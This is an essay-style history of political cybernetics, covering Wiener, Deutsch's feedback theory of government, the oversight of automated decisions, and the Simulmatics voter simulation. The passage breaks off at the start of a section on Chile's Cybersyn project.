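# Political cybernetics, big data and AI: can computers steer a society, and who would oversee them?

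## What political cybernetics was, and what counts as human oversight

Political cybernetics is the study and practice of government as steering by information and feedback. Scholars and officials developed it between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. They thought a government could steer a society roughly as a pilot steers a ship, by finding out where it is and where it is heading, moving the rudder, and checking again. Their attempts relied on little data and slow computers. Governments now hold far more data and can buy far more computing power, which reopens the question of how much of the early trouble came from poor equipment and how much from trying to steer people at all. It also matters who can stop such a system when it goes wrong.

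The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek *kubernetes*, a ship's pilot. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener chose it in the 1940s to name a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener did not know the physicist Ampère had given the same name to the science of government in 1834. Wiener came to the subject through his wartime work on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim at where the plane will be, which means predicting its position and constantly checking the last prediction. Between 1946 and 1953 the ideas spread through a series of conferences funded by the Macy Foundation, an American charity, where mathematicians and engineers met physiologists and anthropologists. According to Carradore (2013), in *Cibernetica e ordine sociale*, the organisers tried to keep the discussion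 apolitical and invited no political scientists.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which the measured result of an action guides the next action. A thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. When its thermometer reads 18, it turns the heating on, and when the reading reaches 20, it turns the heating off. If somebody opens a window, the reading drops and the cycle starts again. The thermostat needs a reading, a target and a heater strong enough for the room, but it doesn't need any information about why the room cooled.

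This is attractive to a government, which rarely knows all the causes of a problem. The political version has the same steps but involves more people. Officials measure something, such as unemployment or the price of bread. They have a model of what changes what, which can be a set of equations or a minister's hunch. They decide, act, and then measure again. To act, they need means of action, which are whatever lets a system change what people do, such as messages, payments, permits or police. A statistics office without these can measure a crisis in detail but can't respond to it.

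Economists tried the idea early. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) describes a machine designed by the economist A. W. H. Phillips, a former electrical engineer, and demonstrated at the London School of Economics in 1949. It stood seven feet tall, and coloured water ran through its pipes to represent consumption, taxes, savings and trade. The operator turned cranks to set tax policy and watched the tanks fill or drain.

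### Deutsch: government as steering

Karl Deutsch (1912–1992) based a theory of politics on the feedback loop. He was a political scientist from Prague who had studied optics and mathematics before earning a doctorate in law. He settled in the United States after the Nazi takeover of the Sudetenland and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he and Wiener became friends. His book *The Nerves of Government* appeared in 1963, and the German edition of 1969 was titled *Politische Kybernetik*. Deutsch wrote that other scholars had studied the state's muscles (its power) or its bones (its laws and institutions). He wanted to study its nerves, the channels that carry messages and decisions, and he suggested treating government somewhat less as a problem of power and somewhat more as a problem of steering.

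Seibel's *Berechnendes Regieren* (2012) describes the block diagram in which Deutsch laid this out. Receptors take in information from outside. After some filtering, it reaches a decision centre, which compares it with memories of the state's past actions and their results. Orders then go out, and information about their results returns through the receptors. Deutsch's main claim was that a state that can no longer learn from this information will not survive in the long run. He thought one could write the history of revolutions as a history of overthrown governments that had poor information about their own countries.

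A loop can exist and still work badly. Deutsch named four quantities that decide how well it works, and Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes his definitions at length:

- **Load** is how far and how fast the target moves. For a government it is the amount of change at home or abroad that it has to cope with.
- **Lag** is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the response. Deutsch counted the time to notice a problem, to decide, to consult, to pass orders down, and for officials and citizens to change their habits.
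- **Gain** is the size of the change that each correction produces.
- **Lead** is how far ahead the system can accurately predict the target's position. Planning boards and intelligence services exist to increase it.

In Deutsch's account, load and lag always lower the chance of success, and lead always raises it. Gain helps up to a point, but too much can do harm. He compared this to driving on an icy road, where the driver has to notice a skid early enough to correct it with small movements of the wheel. Reacting late or turning too hard makes the next skid worse.

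An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a government wants unemployment at 5 per cent, because it believes a lower rate would set off inflation, and a shock pushes the rate to 7. Every quarter the government tries to remove a fixed share *g* of the gap it sees. That share is the gain. Statistics arrive late and measures take time to work, so each quarter's correction answers the situation of two quarters earlier:

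unemployment next quarter = unemployment now − *g* × (unemployment two quarters ago − 5)

Nothing else disturbs this economy. The table gives the unemployment rate under four policies, the first of them with no lag at all.

| Quarter | No lag, g = 0.5 | Lag, g = 0.5 | Lag, g = 1 | Lag, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
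| 3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 13.0 | 4.9 |

Without a lag, halving the gap each quarter works. With the lag, the same policy hits the target exactly in quarter 4 and then overshoots, because the stimulus that officials ordered when the rate was 7 is still arriving. The rate falls to 3.5 and later climbs above 5 again. A government that tries to close the whole gap at once does much worse, with swings that keep growing even though officials follow the same rule throughout. By quarter 10 unemployment is at 13 per cent, far above where the original shock left it. In this equation, the swings die out only if the gain, *g*, stays below about 0.62. Without a lag, the rate eventually settles for any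 gain below 2.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to take small steps, as in the last column, which is slow but avoids the problem almost entirely. The other is lead. A government that could forecast correctly two quarters ahead would wait out the first two quarters and then follow the smooth path of the no-lag column. Small steps have a weakness that doesn't appear in the example because everything else is held constant. If the load is high and new shocks keep coming, a government that closes a fifth of the gap each quarter will always be behind.

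Real economies have lags like these. Sales and employment figures come out weekly, monthly or quarterly, and governments make most tax and spending decisions once a year. Economists also disagree about whether past governments corrected too much or too little, so the right gain is in dispute even in economic policy, the part of government with the best statistics. American Scientist contrasts Ben Bernanke, who blamed timid central banking for part of the depression of the 1930s, with Athanasios Orphanides, who blamed overaggressive corrections for part of the stagnation and inflation of the 1970s.

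### Why the theory needed data

Using Deutsch's four quantities means putting numbers on them, which hardly anybody could do in the 1950s. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, reports an unpublished file among Deutsch's papers in which Deutsch and Wiener tried to model how two nations respond to each other's policies. It has five pages of matrix equations and far too little data to estimate them. Wiener was in any case sceptical about a cybernetic social science, and Deutsch was still answering him in print in 1975, eleven years after Wiener's death.

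Deutsch responded by gathering figures on population movements, how quickly people took up a new language, and flows of trade and mail between countries, according to *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, a memoir by three colleagues (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001). The mail is a good example of his thinking, since letters are communication that somebody has already counted. In a 1960 article, he proposed large cross-national data banks. He thought researchers should start with whatever figures they could get, however poor, and use theory to decide which better ones to look for. He wanted teams from several disciplines, and if possible several countries, to do the work, and he expected them to need new methods of analysis.

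Deutsch put the plan into practice through the Yale Political Data Program, which he set up with the political scientist Harold Lasswell and two younger colleagues, Merritt and Russett, to develop quantitative indicators for testing theories of politics. The programme's first major publication was the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators* of 1964, and it also shared machine-readable data sets with other scholars. American scholars came to know Deutsch chiefly for this kind of work, according to *Anniversary* (2012), a tribute in a Czech sociology journal.

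However, the data was for scholars, who could use a handbook's indicators to compare countries after the event. A government that wants to steer needs regular new data about its own country. Many of the things in Deutsch's theory also had no obvious unit of measurement. When Powell tried to turn his book into a computer model of the US Congress, she listed dozens of quantities, including "propensity to innovate" and "learning capacity", but gave no figures for any of them.

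More data would not have met every objection, because a steering system also needs a target, just as a thermostat needs someone to set the temperature. Seibel argues that Deutsch's German followers, enthusiastic around 1970, got stuck mostly because society had no agreement on what prosperity or happiness meant, and so no target to steer towards. Deutsch allowed for changing goals, but his theory gives little help in choosing between the goals of people who disagree.

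The other objection is that a government may hear a complaint and ignore it because it has the power to. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* makes this case about the Colorado River, where authorities disregarded Mexico, weaker states and small farmers. On this view, the cause was political, and better channels of communication would have changed little. Deutsch had part of an answer. He described power as being able to get away with not learning, and he suspected that too much power may have caused great empires to fail by making them less aware of the world around them. This explains why the powerful stop listening, but it offers no remedy to the people they ignore.

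### The machine à gouverner

The argument about danger is older than Deutsch's book. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out on 22 October 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* published a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian interested in logic, under a headline about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Almost no computers existed at the time, and France had none.

Dubarle started from machines that people had built or could soon build, such as anti-aircraft predictors, chess players and machines to run the postal cheque service. He then imagined one that would collect information on production, markets and average human psychology, and work out how a situation was most likely to develop. He applied game theory, the mathematics of players who each choose the best reply to the others. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game at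 once. It could leave everybody else a choice between immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, without using violence.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, for two reasons. The first was the volume of information, an obstacle that better equipment could remove. The second was that predictions about people do not stay true, because the rules of human affairs change during the game, partly as the players react to the results. He cited the failure of the Gallup poll in the American election a few weeks earlier. He saw only two conditions that would hold the game steady. Either a skilled player exploits the ignorance of the masses, or people agree, for the sake of stability, to hand their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. Both led to what he called "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". By 1950 he was less alarmed, and wrote in the review *Esprit* that the resources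 for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

The problem of unstable predictions came back in economics in 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that models used for policy fail because people learn the policy and change their behaviour, which undoes the assumptions in the model. A related problem is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. American Scientist reports two replies to Lucas. The first is that circularity is normal in any feedback system, and a well-designed loop can become stable even though each side keeps responding to the other. The second is that when Ray Fair of Yale tested versions of an American economic model in which people look ahead to future policy, the results suggested that such behaviour is not common in the real economy. This is some reassurance for central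 banks, but it may not apply to a police register or a benefit rule, where the people affected have strong reasons to find out how the system works and get round it.

Wiener thought the review penetrating and quoted it at length in his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), but he was more worried that a person or a group would use the machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was much too crude to take control by itself. Political leaders might not even need the hardware, because they could apply techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing so.

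Wiener thought machines did not yet dominate society because a machine "cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability" in human affairs. People differ too much and do too many unlikely things. Machines could dominate, he wrote, only in a society where the statistical differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made a related point with his law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel. Stafford Beer later applied this law to the management of firms and of Chilean industry.

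Wiener wrote that this weakness saves us "so far". The protection may not last, because it depends on people varying more than a machine can handle. Machines can get better at handling individual differences, or an administration can make people more alike in the respects it cares about, by offering them a few boxes to tick and refusing everything that fits none of them. Wiener later grew less relaxed, and wrote in the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon".

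### Two fears, and what oversight requires

In the same chapter, Wiener had a second worry, separate from the one about domination: that people would hand decisions to machines and stop thinking about them. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the magic charms in stories that grant a wish word for word with terrible results, so he thought people should examine how it works before letting it decide anything. A machine that can learn may not decide as its makers would have. If the designers of a chess machine left the rules of chess open to learning instead of fixing them as constraints, he warned, it might turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. In his view, anyone who hands a decision to either kind of machine and stops thinking about it has thrown away responsibility for it. He added that offices, armies and corporations can also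 be machines in this sense when they use people as cogs.

One fear is that a few people will control everyone else, and another is that nobody will be in control. The first comes true under a dictator who has excellent data, reads every report and can halt any operation, so that the system does exactly what the dictator wants. The second comes true in a benefits office where the software flags a claimant, the clerk assumes the software is right, and the manager assumes the clerk has checked. The office can then reach a wrong result that nobody there wants.

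People often offer human oversight as the cure for both. The phrase means little if it only means that a person sits somewhere in the process. Meaningful human oversight is oversight by people who have the information, time, competence and authority to change or stop a decision. Take the clerk who reviews flagged claims:

- She lacks **information** if the screen shows a risk score and not the facts behind it.
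- She lacks **time** if she has a minute for each file and needs twenty.
- She lacks **competence** if she cannot tell a plausible score from a faulty one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it, makes this harder than it sounds.
- She lacks **authority** if she can write a note of disagreement but the letter demanding repayment goes out regardless.

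If any one condition is missing, the review becomes a formality, even though an organisation chart will usually still show a reviewer. Evidence is needed to tell whether a review that looks adequate on paper works in practice, and Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal provide a lot of it.

Oversight also slows the feedback loop, because every check adds what Deutsch called lag. He listed consultation and participation among the sources of delay, so an official who wants a faster loop will be tempted to take the people out of it. The unemployment example suggests that a government can sometimes accept the delay and take smaller steps instead, which seems reasonable for a pension rule but unwise in an epidemic.

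Giving the overseer more authority does not always make people safer, either. An override button addresses the fear that nobody is in control if a competent official holds it, but it makes domination easier if it is given to a ruler whom nobody can remove. To guard against domination, the four conditions have to hold for somebody outside the ruler's command, such as a court, a parliament or a newspaper with access to the files.

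This leaves five questions to put to any government that claims to steer by feedback. What did it measure? What model did it use? What action followed? How were errors reported back? Who could stop it? The question about errors is the easiest to leave out of official descriptions, since a system can collect millions of readings about people without giving them a way to report that a reading is wrong. An answer to the last question should name a person or body and include some evidence that they have ever stopped anything.

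## Simulmatics: a computer model of American voters, 1959–1970

The Simulmatics Corporation sold computer simulations of human behaviour, first to politicians and then to newspapers, advertisers and the American military. According to Digital Trends, Edward Greenfield, an advertising man, had the company running by early 1959, and it was bankrupt by August 1970. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the research. He worked with Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, and William McPhee, a sociologist at Columbia. Deutsch and Wiener had hardly any data for their equations, but Pool's team began with a large stock of data that pollsters had already collected for other purposes.

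### From old polls to simulated states

Polling companies had questioned Americans about politics for years and kept the answers on punched cards. Simulmatics gathered about 130,000 of these interviews and ran them through an IBM 704 computer, according to *Summer Rerun* (2018), a Chicago Boyz blog essay on the firm. Pool and Abelson described the project in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

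Simulmatics sorted the people in the polls into 480 voter types rather than trying to model individuals. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review of work that uses language models as stand-ins for groups of people, gives the example "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". Simulmatics also sorted people by party, and counted anyone who was neither a Democrat (45 per cent of Americans in 1960) nor a Republican (31 per cent) as an independent, according to *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal.

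The old polls had asked about similar things in different words, so the team also grouped the questions into issue clusters. There were 52 clusters, according to an extract on History News Network from a history of the firm. For each voter type and cluster, the computer stored how many people had answered and how their answers were split.

To estimate a state's vote, the team needed to know how many voters of each type lived there. It then took a weighted average:

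Kennedy's share in a state = the sum, over all types, of (the type's share of the state's voters) × (Kennedy's share within the type)

This got round a serious shortage of interviews in individual states. A national poll of 1,500 people might include only five or ten from Nebraska, too few to predict the state's vote. But if rural Protestant women on low incomes vote much the same way across the Midwest, interviews from Iowa and Kansas can help to fill the gap. The method depends on that similarity, so it goes wrong wherever a state has something peculiar about it, such as a popular governor or a closed factory.

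The data was thin despite the 130,000 interviews. Spread over 480 voter types, they come to about 270 people each, which gives a margin of error of around six percentage points on a question that everybody answered. Most questions appeared in only some of the polls, and there were 24,960 combinations of type and issue to fill, so many combinations must have rested on a few dozen answers or none. Adding many types together partly cancels sampling errors, but not errors in the assumptions. Greenfield and Pool nonetheless offered clients great precision. In a passage reproduced on the history website Bunk, they said they could predict how a candidate's strong civil rights speech in the deep South would affect each of 1,000 sub-groups, and from that predict a change of a small fraction of a per cent.

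### Voters pulled two ways

The Kennedy campaign most needed to know how John F. Kennedy's Catholicism would affect the vote. No Catholic had ever been president, and the 1950s polls in the archive could not show how people would vote with a Catholic at the top of the ticket. The team had to estimate this from other things it knew.

The model took its theory from earlier voting research at Columbia, including *Voting* (1954), which McPhee co-wrote. Voters are under cross-pressure when their party pulls them one way and their church or neighbours pull them the other. The Columbia researchers found that such voters tend to decide late and lose interest, and some don't vote. In 1960, Protestant Democrats and Catholic Republicans were under cross-pressure. Protestant Republicans were not, so the team could carry that group's earlier vote forward.

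The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified form of the rule. In an ordinary election, 80 per cent of 1,000 rural Protestant Democrats favour the Democrat, and 80 per cent of the group turn out. Older polls show that a quarter of voters of this type would refuse to vote for a Catholic. The rule therefore moves a quarter of the Democratic supporters to Nixon, which leaves Kennedy with 60 per cent. It then lowers turnout to 70 per cent, because some of those who feel torn will not vote. For 1,000 Catholic Republicans, the rule works in the opposite direction and moves a third of the Republican supporters to Kennedy.

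| Per 1,000 people | Turnout | Democratic votes | Republican votes | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats, ordinary election | 80% | 640 | 160 | +480 |
| Protestant Democrats, Catholic candidate | 70% | 420 | 280 | +140 |
| Catholic Republicans, ordinary election | 80% | 80 | 720 | −640 |
| Catholic Republicans, Catholic candidate | 70% | 280 | 420 | −140 |

Kennedy loses 340 votes of his lead among the Protestant Democrats and gains 500 among the Catholic Republicans. Religion therefore hurts him in a state with three Protestant Democrats for every Catholic Republican, but helps him where the two types are equally common. A candidate can lose some states and win others because of the same national issue, and a national poll would not show this.

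Someone has to choose every number in the rule. In the real model, the equation for Protestant Republicans started from the vote of 1956, when Eisenhower won by a landslide. *Election Simulation* points out that this built an attraction to Nixon into the result. A different base year would have given a different Kennedy vote from the same interviews.

### What the Kennedy campaign was told

Greenfield and his colleagues first sold the Simulmatics project, then called Project Macroscope, to the Democratic Advisory Council, whose members mostly hoped to nominate Adlai Stevenson again rather than Kennedy. The first study was about Black voters. *All the King's Data* (Lepore, 2020) describes an early exchange about whether to go ahead. Newton Minow, a lawyer close to Stevenson, thought the project immoral and asked the historian Arthur Schlesinger for advice. Schlesinger replied that he felt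 much the same, and disliked the idea of a politician holding back a remark until somebody had "cleared" it with a computer. Even so, Schlesinger decided not to obstruct the project, because he believed in science and did not want to choke off new ideas.

After Kennedy won the nomination, his brother Robert, who ran the campaign, wanted to know how to handle religion. Kennedy could play the subject down, or he could discuss it openly and condemn voting against a Catholic as bigotry. Simulmatics recommended discussing it openly. Chicago Boyz quotes the firm's reasoning that Kennedy had already "lost the bulk of the votes he would lose" if the campaign turned bitter. Hostile Protestants had already left, but an open argument might bring in Catholics and people who disliked prejudice, who had not yet rallied to him. The firm estimated that with such an argument Kennedy would lose eleven states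 with 122 electoral votes and gain six with 132.

The net gain was ten of the country's 537 electoral votes. The six states averaged 22 each, so a mistake about one typical state would have turned the gain into a loss. The stronger part of the advice was the qualitative point that the damage was already done.

Less than three weeks after Robert Kennedy received the report, his brother John spoke about his faith to a gathering of Protestant ministers in Houston. The report may have prompted the speech, but there are other possible explanations. A few days earlier, a group of prominent Protestant clergymen had publicly questioned whether a Catholic president could be independent of the Vatican, and John Kennedy had to respond. He had also faced the religious issue in the West Virginia primary that spring. He also had data from the pollster Louis Harris, who worked for him full time, as the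 political scientist Altschuler describes.

The people involved disagreed about it too. Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, said "We did not use the machine". *The Victory Lab*, a later book on campaign science, treats this as a lie. A campaign has reason to deny that a computer writes its speeches, while the company that runs the computer has reason to hint that it does. Even a signed note from Kennedy agreeing with the report would not settle whether the model affected the result, because we would also have to know that he would otherwise have kept quiet and that the speech gained more votes than it lost. Kennedy won the popular vote by 0.2 per cent, according to the JFK Library's *A Tale of Two Campaigns*. Almost anything the campaign did could have decided an election that close, and nobody can test what would have happened without it.

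### How well the simulation matched the results

*Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) reports that the simulation predicted the elections of 1960 and 1964 "with 82% accuracy". The figure is almost certainly a misreading of a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and actual Kennedy vote across northern states. *Election Simulation* uses correlations and root-mean-square errors (the typical size of an error). Pool wrote to its author that giving larger states more weight made little difference.

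A correlation measures whether the simulation put the states in roughly the right order, from best to worst for Kennedy, but not whether it got his level of support right. Adding six points to his simulated vote in every state would leave the correlation at 0.82, but the forecast would then name the wrong winner in several states.

The simulation did well compared with a simple guess that each state would lean the way it did last time. Across the states outside the South, the official returns for 1956 and 1960 correlate at only about 0.45. Squaring the correlations shows that the 1956 results account for about a fifth of the differences between states in 1960, and the simulation accounts for about two-thirds.

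The simulation benefited from one large, well-known change between the 1956 and 1960 elections, which was that the Democrats nominated a Catholic. Kennedy improved most on Stevenson's vote in Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut, which were among the most Catholic states in the country. A hand calculation that used church membership figures to add points to the 1956 results in proportion to each state's Catholic population could probably have captured much of the same improvement. The 480 voter types may have added something more, but the correlation alone does not show how much.

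Lyndon Johnson won 44 of the 50 states in 1964, so predicting a Johnson win in every state would have been right 88 per cent of the time. If the 82 per cent figure is the share of states called correctly, it is worse than that.

Ordinary polls set a high standard for predicting the national vote. Time reported during the 1960 campaign that Gallup's findings had deviated from election results by only 1.7 per cent since 1948. The same report gave Gallup's figures from just after the Republican convention, 50 per cent for Nixon and 44 for Kennedy. These were far from the near tie in November, but they described opinion at the time, and Gallup did not offer them as a forecast. Party-sponsored polls were less reliable. Hennessy and Hennessy (1961), in *The Prediction of Close Elections*, examined 36 measurements of voting intention and found that such polls overestimated the vote for the sponsor's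 candidate. They suggested that the pollsters may have wanted to please their sponsors.

Simulmatics was selling answers to "what if" questions, which polls could not provide. The match with the election results is weak evidence that it could provide them. Kennedy spoke openly about religion in his 1960 campaign, so the results can be compared only with the simulation in which he did so. The firm's advice depended on how that simulation differed from one in which he stayed silent, and there are no results to compare with the second simulation because that campaign never took place.

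### The people machine in public

The public found out about Simulmatics' work after the election, when *Harper's* published Thomas B. Morgan's article "The People Machine" in January 1961. According to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*, the reaction was almost universal condemnation. Critics thought the technique gave an unfair or even sinister advantage and sorted people into categories as though they were things.

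Harold Lasswell of Yale, who had set up the Yale data programme with Deutsch, called the model "the A-bomb of the social sciences" and compared it to the experiment at Stagg Field in Chicago, where physicists had produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He meant this as praise for the breakthrough, though the comparison would hardly have reassured most readers in 1961. Lasswell also remarked that one cannot simulate the consequences of simulation. A model of voters, candidates and issues leaves out what happens in a country when candidates have such models, opponents buy their own, and voters know that a speech may have been tested on a simulated version of them. This goes further than performative prediction, because the practice of forecasting changes the institution and not just one outcome.

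Eugene Burdick, a political scientist and bestselling novelist, wrote a thriller about the same worry. In *The 480* (1964), named after the voter types, a group of Republicans hires Simulation Enterprises to help elect John Thatch president. Thatch is an engineer who became famous for defusing a confrontation between Indians and Pakistanis at a bridge his company was building. The consultants say they can predict how people will react to situations nobody has asked them about. In his preface, which The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes, Burdick wrote that the new experts he had met, who worked with slide rules and computers, meant the public no harm but might still rebuild American politics.

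In Burdick's novel, candidates say what the tests recommend, until it is hard to tell what any of them would have said otherwise. This fear doesn't fit neatly with either of Wiener's, because it requires neither a dictator nor people who have stopped thinking. But the novel greatly overstated what Simulmatics could do. Its consultants can foresee reactions to events without precedent, which is where the real model was weakest.

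Voters in 1960 could not object to the work because it was secret until it was over. The clients could have stopped it. Minow and Schlesinger both had misgivings at the start, but Schlesinger let the project go ahead. The model could only produce reports, and a politician had to decide whether to act on them. This was a safeguard, but it protected the candidate's freedom to choose rather than the voters'.

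### Vietnam, Camelot and the riots

After 1960 the firm looked for other customers. *The New York Times* hired it to help with election coverage but cancelled the contract after buggy trials. Large advertising agencies had the consumer data Simulmatics needed, but some, such as BBDO, preferred to build their own systems rather than share it. Digital Trends says it is unclear how, or whether, anyone used the firm's reports. The Pentagon was a more willing buyer. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) asked Simulmatics for a proposal on "dealing with the problems of counter-insurgency", and the firm went to Vietnam in the mid-1960s. Pool hoped to predict insurgency and prevent it.

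This was a much harder problem than an American election. In the United States, the firm had years of polls, a census and official results that eventually showed whether it was right. Rural Vietnam had few of these, and villagers in a war zone had good reasons not to tell interviewers the truth. The firm's jobs included studying the Hamlet Evaluation System, through which American advisers graded the security of thousands of hamlets each month. The system resembled a feedback loop because it regularly measured what the war was supposed to change, but the advisers were partly responsible for progress in the hamlets they graded, so errors could pass up the chain of command without anyone having a reason to correct them.

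Simulmatics was one of several attempts to use social science to prevent revolutions. Project Camelot, the most notorious, was a US Army programme that began in 1964 under a research office at American University in Washington. Its planners wanted a general model of the causes of internal war in developing countries, and of what a government could do to prevent it. They expected to spend several million dollars. In 1965 Chilean academics learned that the US military was behind the project, and the Chilean press and Congress protested. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, cancelled it before the main research had started.

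People outside Camelot were able to stop it because a scholar who had refused to take part showed the documents to colleagues, and because they had a legislature that could embarrass Washington. They objected to who was studying whom, and for what purpose, so they did not need to prove that the model was inaccurate, and a better model would have given them more to object to.

In the United States, Simulmatics claimed that it could predict when race riots would occur. Its surviving work for the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders, which President Johnson appointed after the riots of 1967, is a more modest study of press and television coverage. *News Media Coverage of the 1967 Urban Riots* (Chaneles, 1968) reports the study's counts. In the television coverage of Detroit, for example, scenes of the aftermath or of normal activity appeared 159 times, scenes of police or troops controlling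 or containing the riot 126 times, and arrests 53 times. Local stations accounted for most of these scenes. Such counts can be used to test a claim that television showed nothing but violence, but they describe coverage of past riots and can't be used to predict when or where the next one will occur.

By the late 1960s Pool's military work had made him a target for student protesters at MIT. They also campaigned against Project Cambridge, a Defense Department-funded plan to build computing tools for the behavioural sciences. Simulmatics ran out of military contracts, and in August 1970 it was bankrupt.

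### Why it failed

Computer speed was a minor problem for the firm, and a machine a million times faster would have produced the same report on Catholics sooner. Estimating every state's vote from 480 voter types takes about 23,000 multiplications, which an IBM 704 could do in seconds or at most minutes. Punching, checking and loading the cards took far longer, and bugs caused the trouble at *The New York Times*.

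Scarce data did more harm, as Abelson (1978) explains with unusual frankness in *Memorandum of Interest*. He and Pool had tried to define issue clusters that would hold for both the previous decade and the next one. He wrote that the attempt, in its broadest aspect, was "an obvious failure". The Catholic issue, on which their best-known work rested, was almost entirely new, and a data bank compiled in 1955 would have contained nothing about it. He also noted that the cluster of worries about campus dissent, racial unrest and permissiveness, which seemed so important in 1970, had almost vanished by 1976. Hardly anyone in 1970 would have known that trust in government would replace it.

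More interviews would help with only some of this, because choosing what to ask requires a theory, and Abelson thought the available theories were poor. Models based on group membership predict loyal voters well, but elections depend on people who defect from their group or never had one. Among these voters, he wrote, the unexplained variance decides the outcome. When he helped Jimmy Carter's pollsters in 1976, he found that the useful questions came from a sense of what was on people's minds that month. One, which no standard list of issues would have included, was whether voters should judge Gerald Ford by his own two years in office or by all eight years of Republican government.

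Abelson also noticed that researchers had large files of voters' answers but almost no systematic record of what voters had been responding to, such as each week's advertisements, slogans and headlines. He proposed an archive of these. In terms of a feedback loop, the team had readings of the system's state but no log of the inputs that might have changed it, which made it very difficult to learn what effect those inputs had.

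Simulmatics' product disappointed because of problems with its data and theory, but the firm could not survive that disappointment because it also lost legitimacy. Once newspapers and advertisers had gone elsewhere, it depended heavily on military money. When the Vietnam War became hated on American campuses, the academics who gave the firm its standing suffered for their association with it. An accurate model might have kept the advertisers, but it would not have calmed the students, who objected to the purpose of the firm's work in Vietnam.

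### Forerunner or footnote

Historians disagree about how much of this matters now. Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, argues in the book *If Then* and in the *Nature* article *Scientists Use Big Data to Sway Elections and Predict Riots: Welcome to the 1960s* (2020) that Simulmatics was the forerunner of today's data politics. In a passage of the book quoted by Digital Trends, she writes that by the early twenty-first century the firm's mission had become that of many corporations: "Collect data. Write code. Detect patterns. Target ads."

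McKelvey (2026), in *SimPolitics*, follows computers in American politics from the 1960s to the late 1980s and comes to a different view. McKelvey admires Lepore's book but was struck by an older one, *Computers and Political Campaigning* (1972), in which Simulmatics "only gets a footnote" before the discussion moves on to databases, direct mail and other routine tools. McKelvey draws a similar lesson from the wider history: databases and direct mail seemed dull but changed what campaigns did, while the grand simulations mostly affected what people imagined computers could do.

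Evidence from the period supports McKelvey on the practical side and suggests that campaign specialists did not need a theory of the American voter to make use of computers. An article in Creative Computing (1977) describes a flourishing trade in computerised mailing lists. Fundraisers such as Richard Viguerie, who worked only for very conservative candidates, used lists of people who had already given money to a candidate or to someone similar. Another passage from the same anthology, edited by David Ahl, describes a canvassing specialist who "takes what the politician has always done" and does it faster and more accurately.

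Direct mail also had the feedback that Simulmatics lacked. Suppose a fundraiser sends 1,000 letters to each of two lists, and one brings in 30 donations and the other 8. Within weeks the fundraiser knows which list to use again and can test a different opening line in the next letter. The fundraiser acts by sending letters and measures the result in donations, and a mistake costs a few hundred dollars in postage. Simulmatics worked with types of people, not names and addresses, so it could not write to anyone, and it got only one set of presidential election results every four years.

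Lepore's argument is stronger as a history of an ambition. After 1970, people still wanted to try questions on an imaginary public before putting them to the real one. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* opens with the People Machine before turning to its modern successors. But Simulmatics managed only the first three of the four steps in Lepore's summary, and those on a small scale. It never reached the last step, targeting, which gave later campaigns a quick way to find out when they were wrong.

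## Cybersyn: steering Chile's state industries by telex, 1971–1973

Unlike Simulmatics, the Chilean government could act on its results and check them quickly, because it owned the factories it wanted to measure and could collect new figures from them every day. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had won the presidency in 1970 and promised to change the economy by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies.

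The historian Eden Medina based *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), the main history of the project, on Stafford Beer's papers and interviews with the people involved. According to her account, workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's list. The government sent in its own managers, called interventors, but it divided these posts equally among the coalition's parties, and some appointees were incompetent or corrupt.

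Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency that had to run the state industries. In July 1971 he wrote to Beer, a British consultant who had applied cybernetics to steelmaking, and Beer arrived in November. They called their system Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

They began with what Deutsch called lag. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer wrote that rich countries waited about nine months for a full picture of their own economies, so most of their decisions were out of step with events. Chile's statistics took about six months, the same two-quarter delay that produced the swings in the unemployment example.

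### One computer and 400 telex machines

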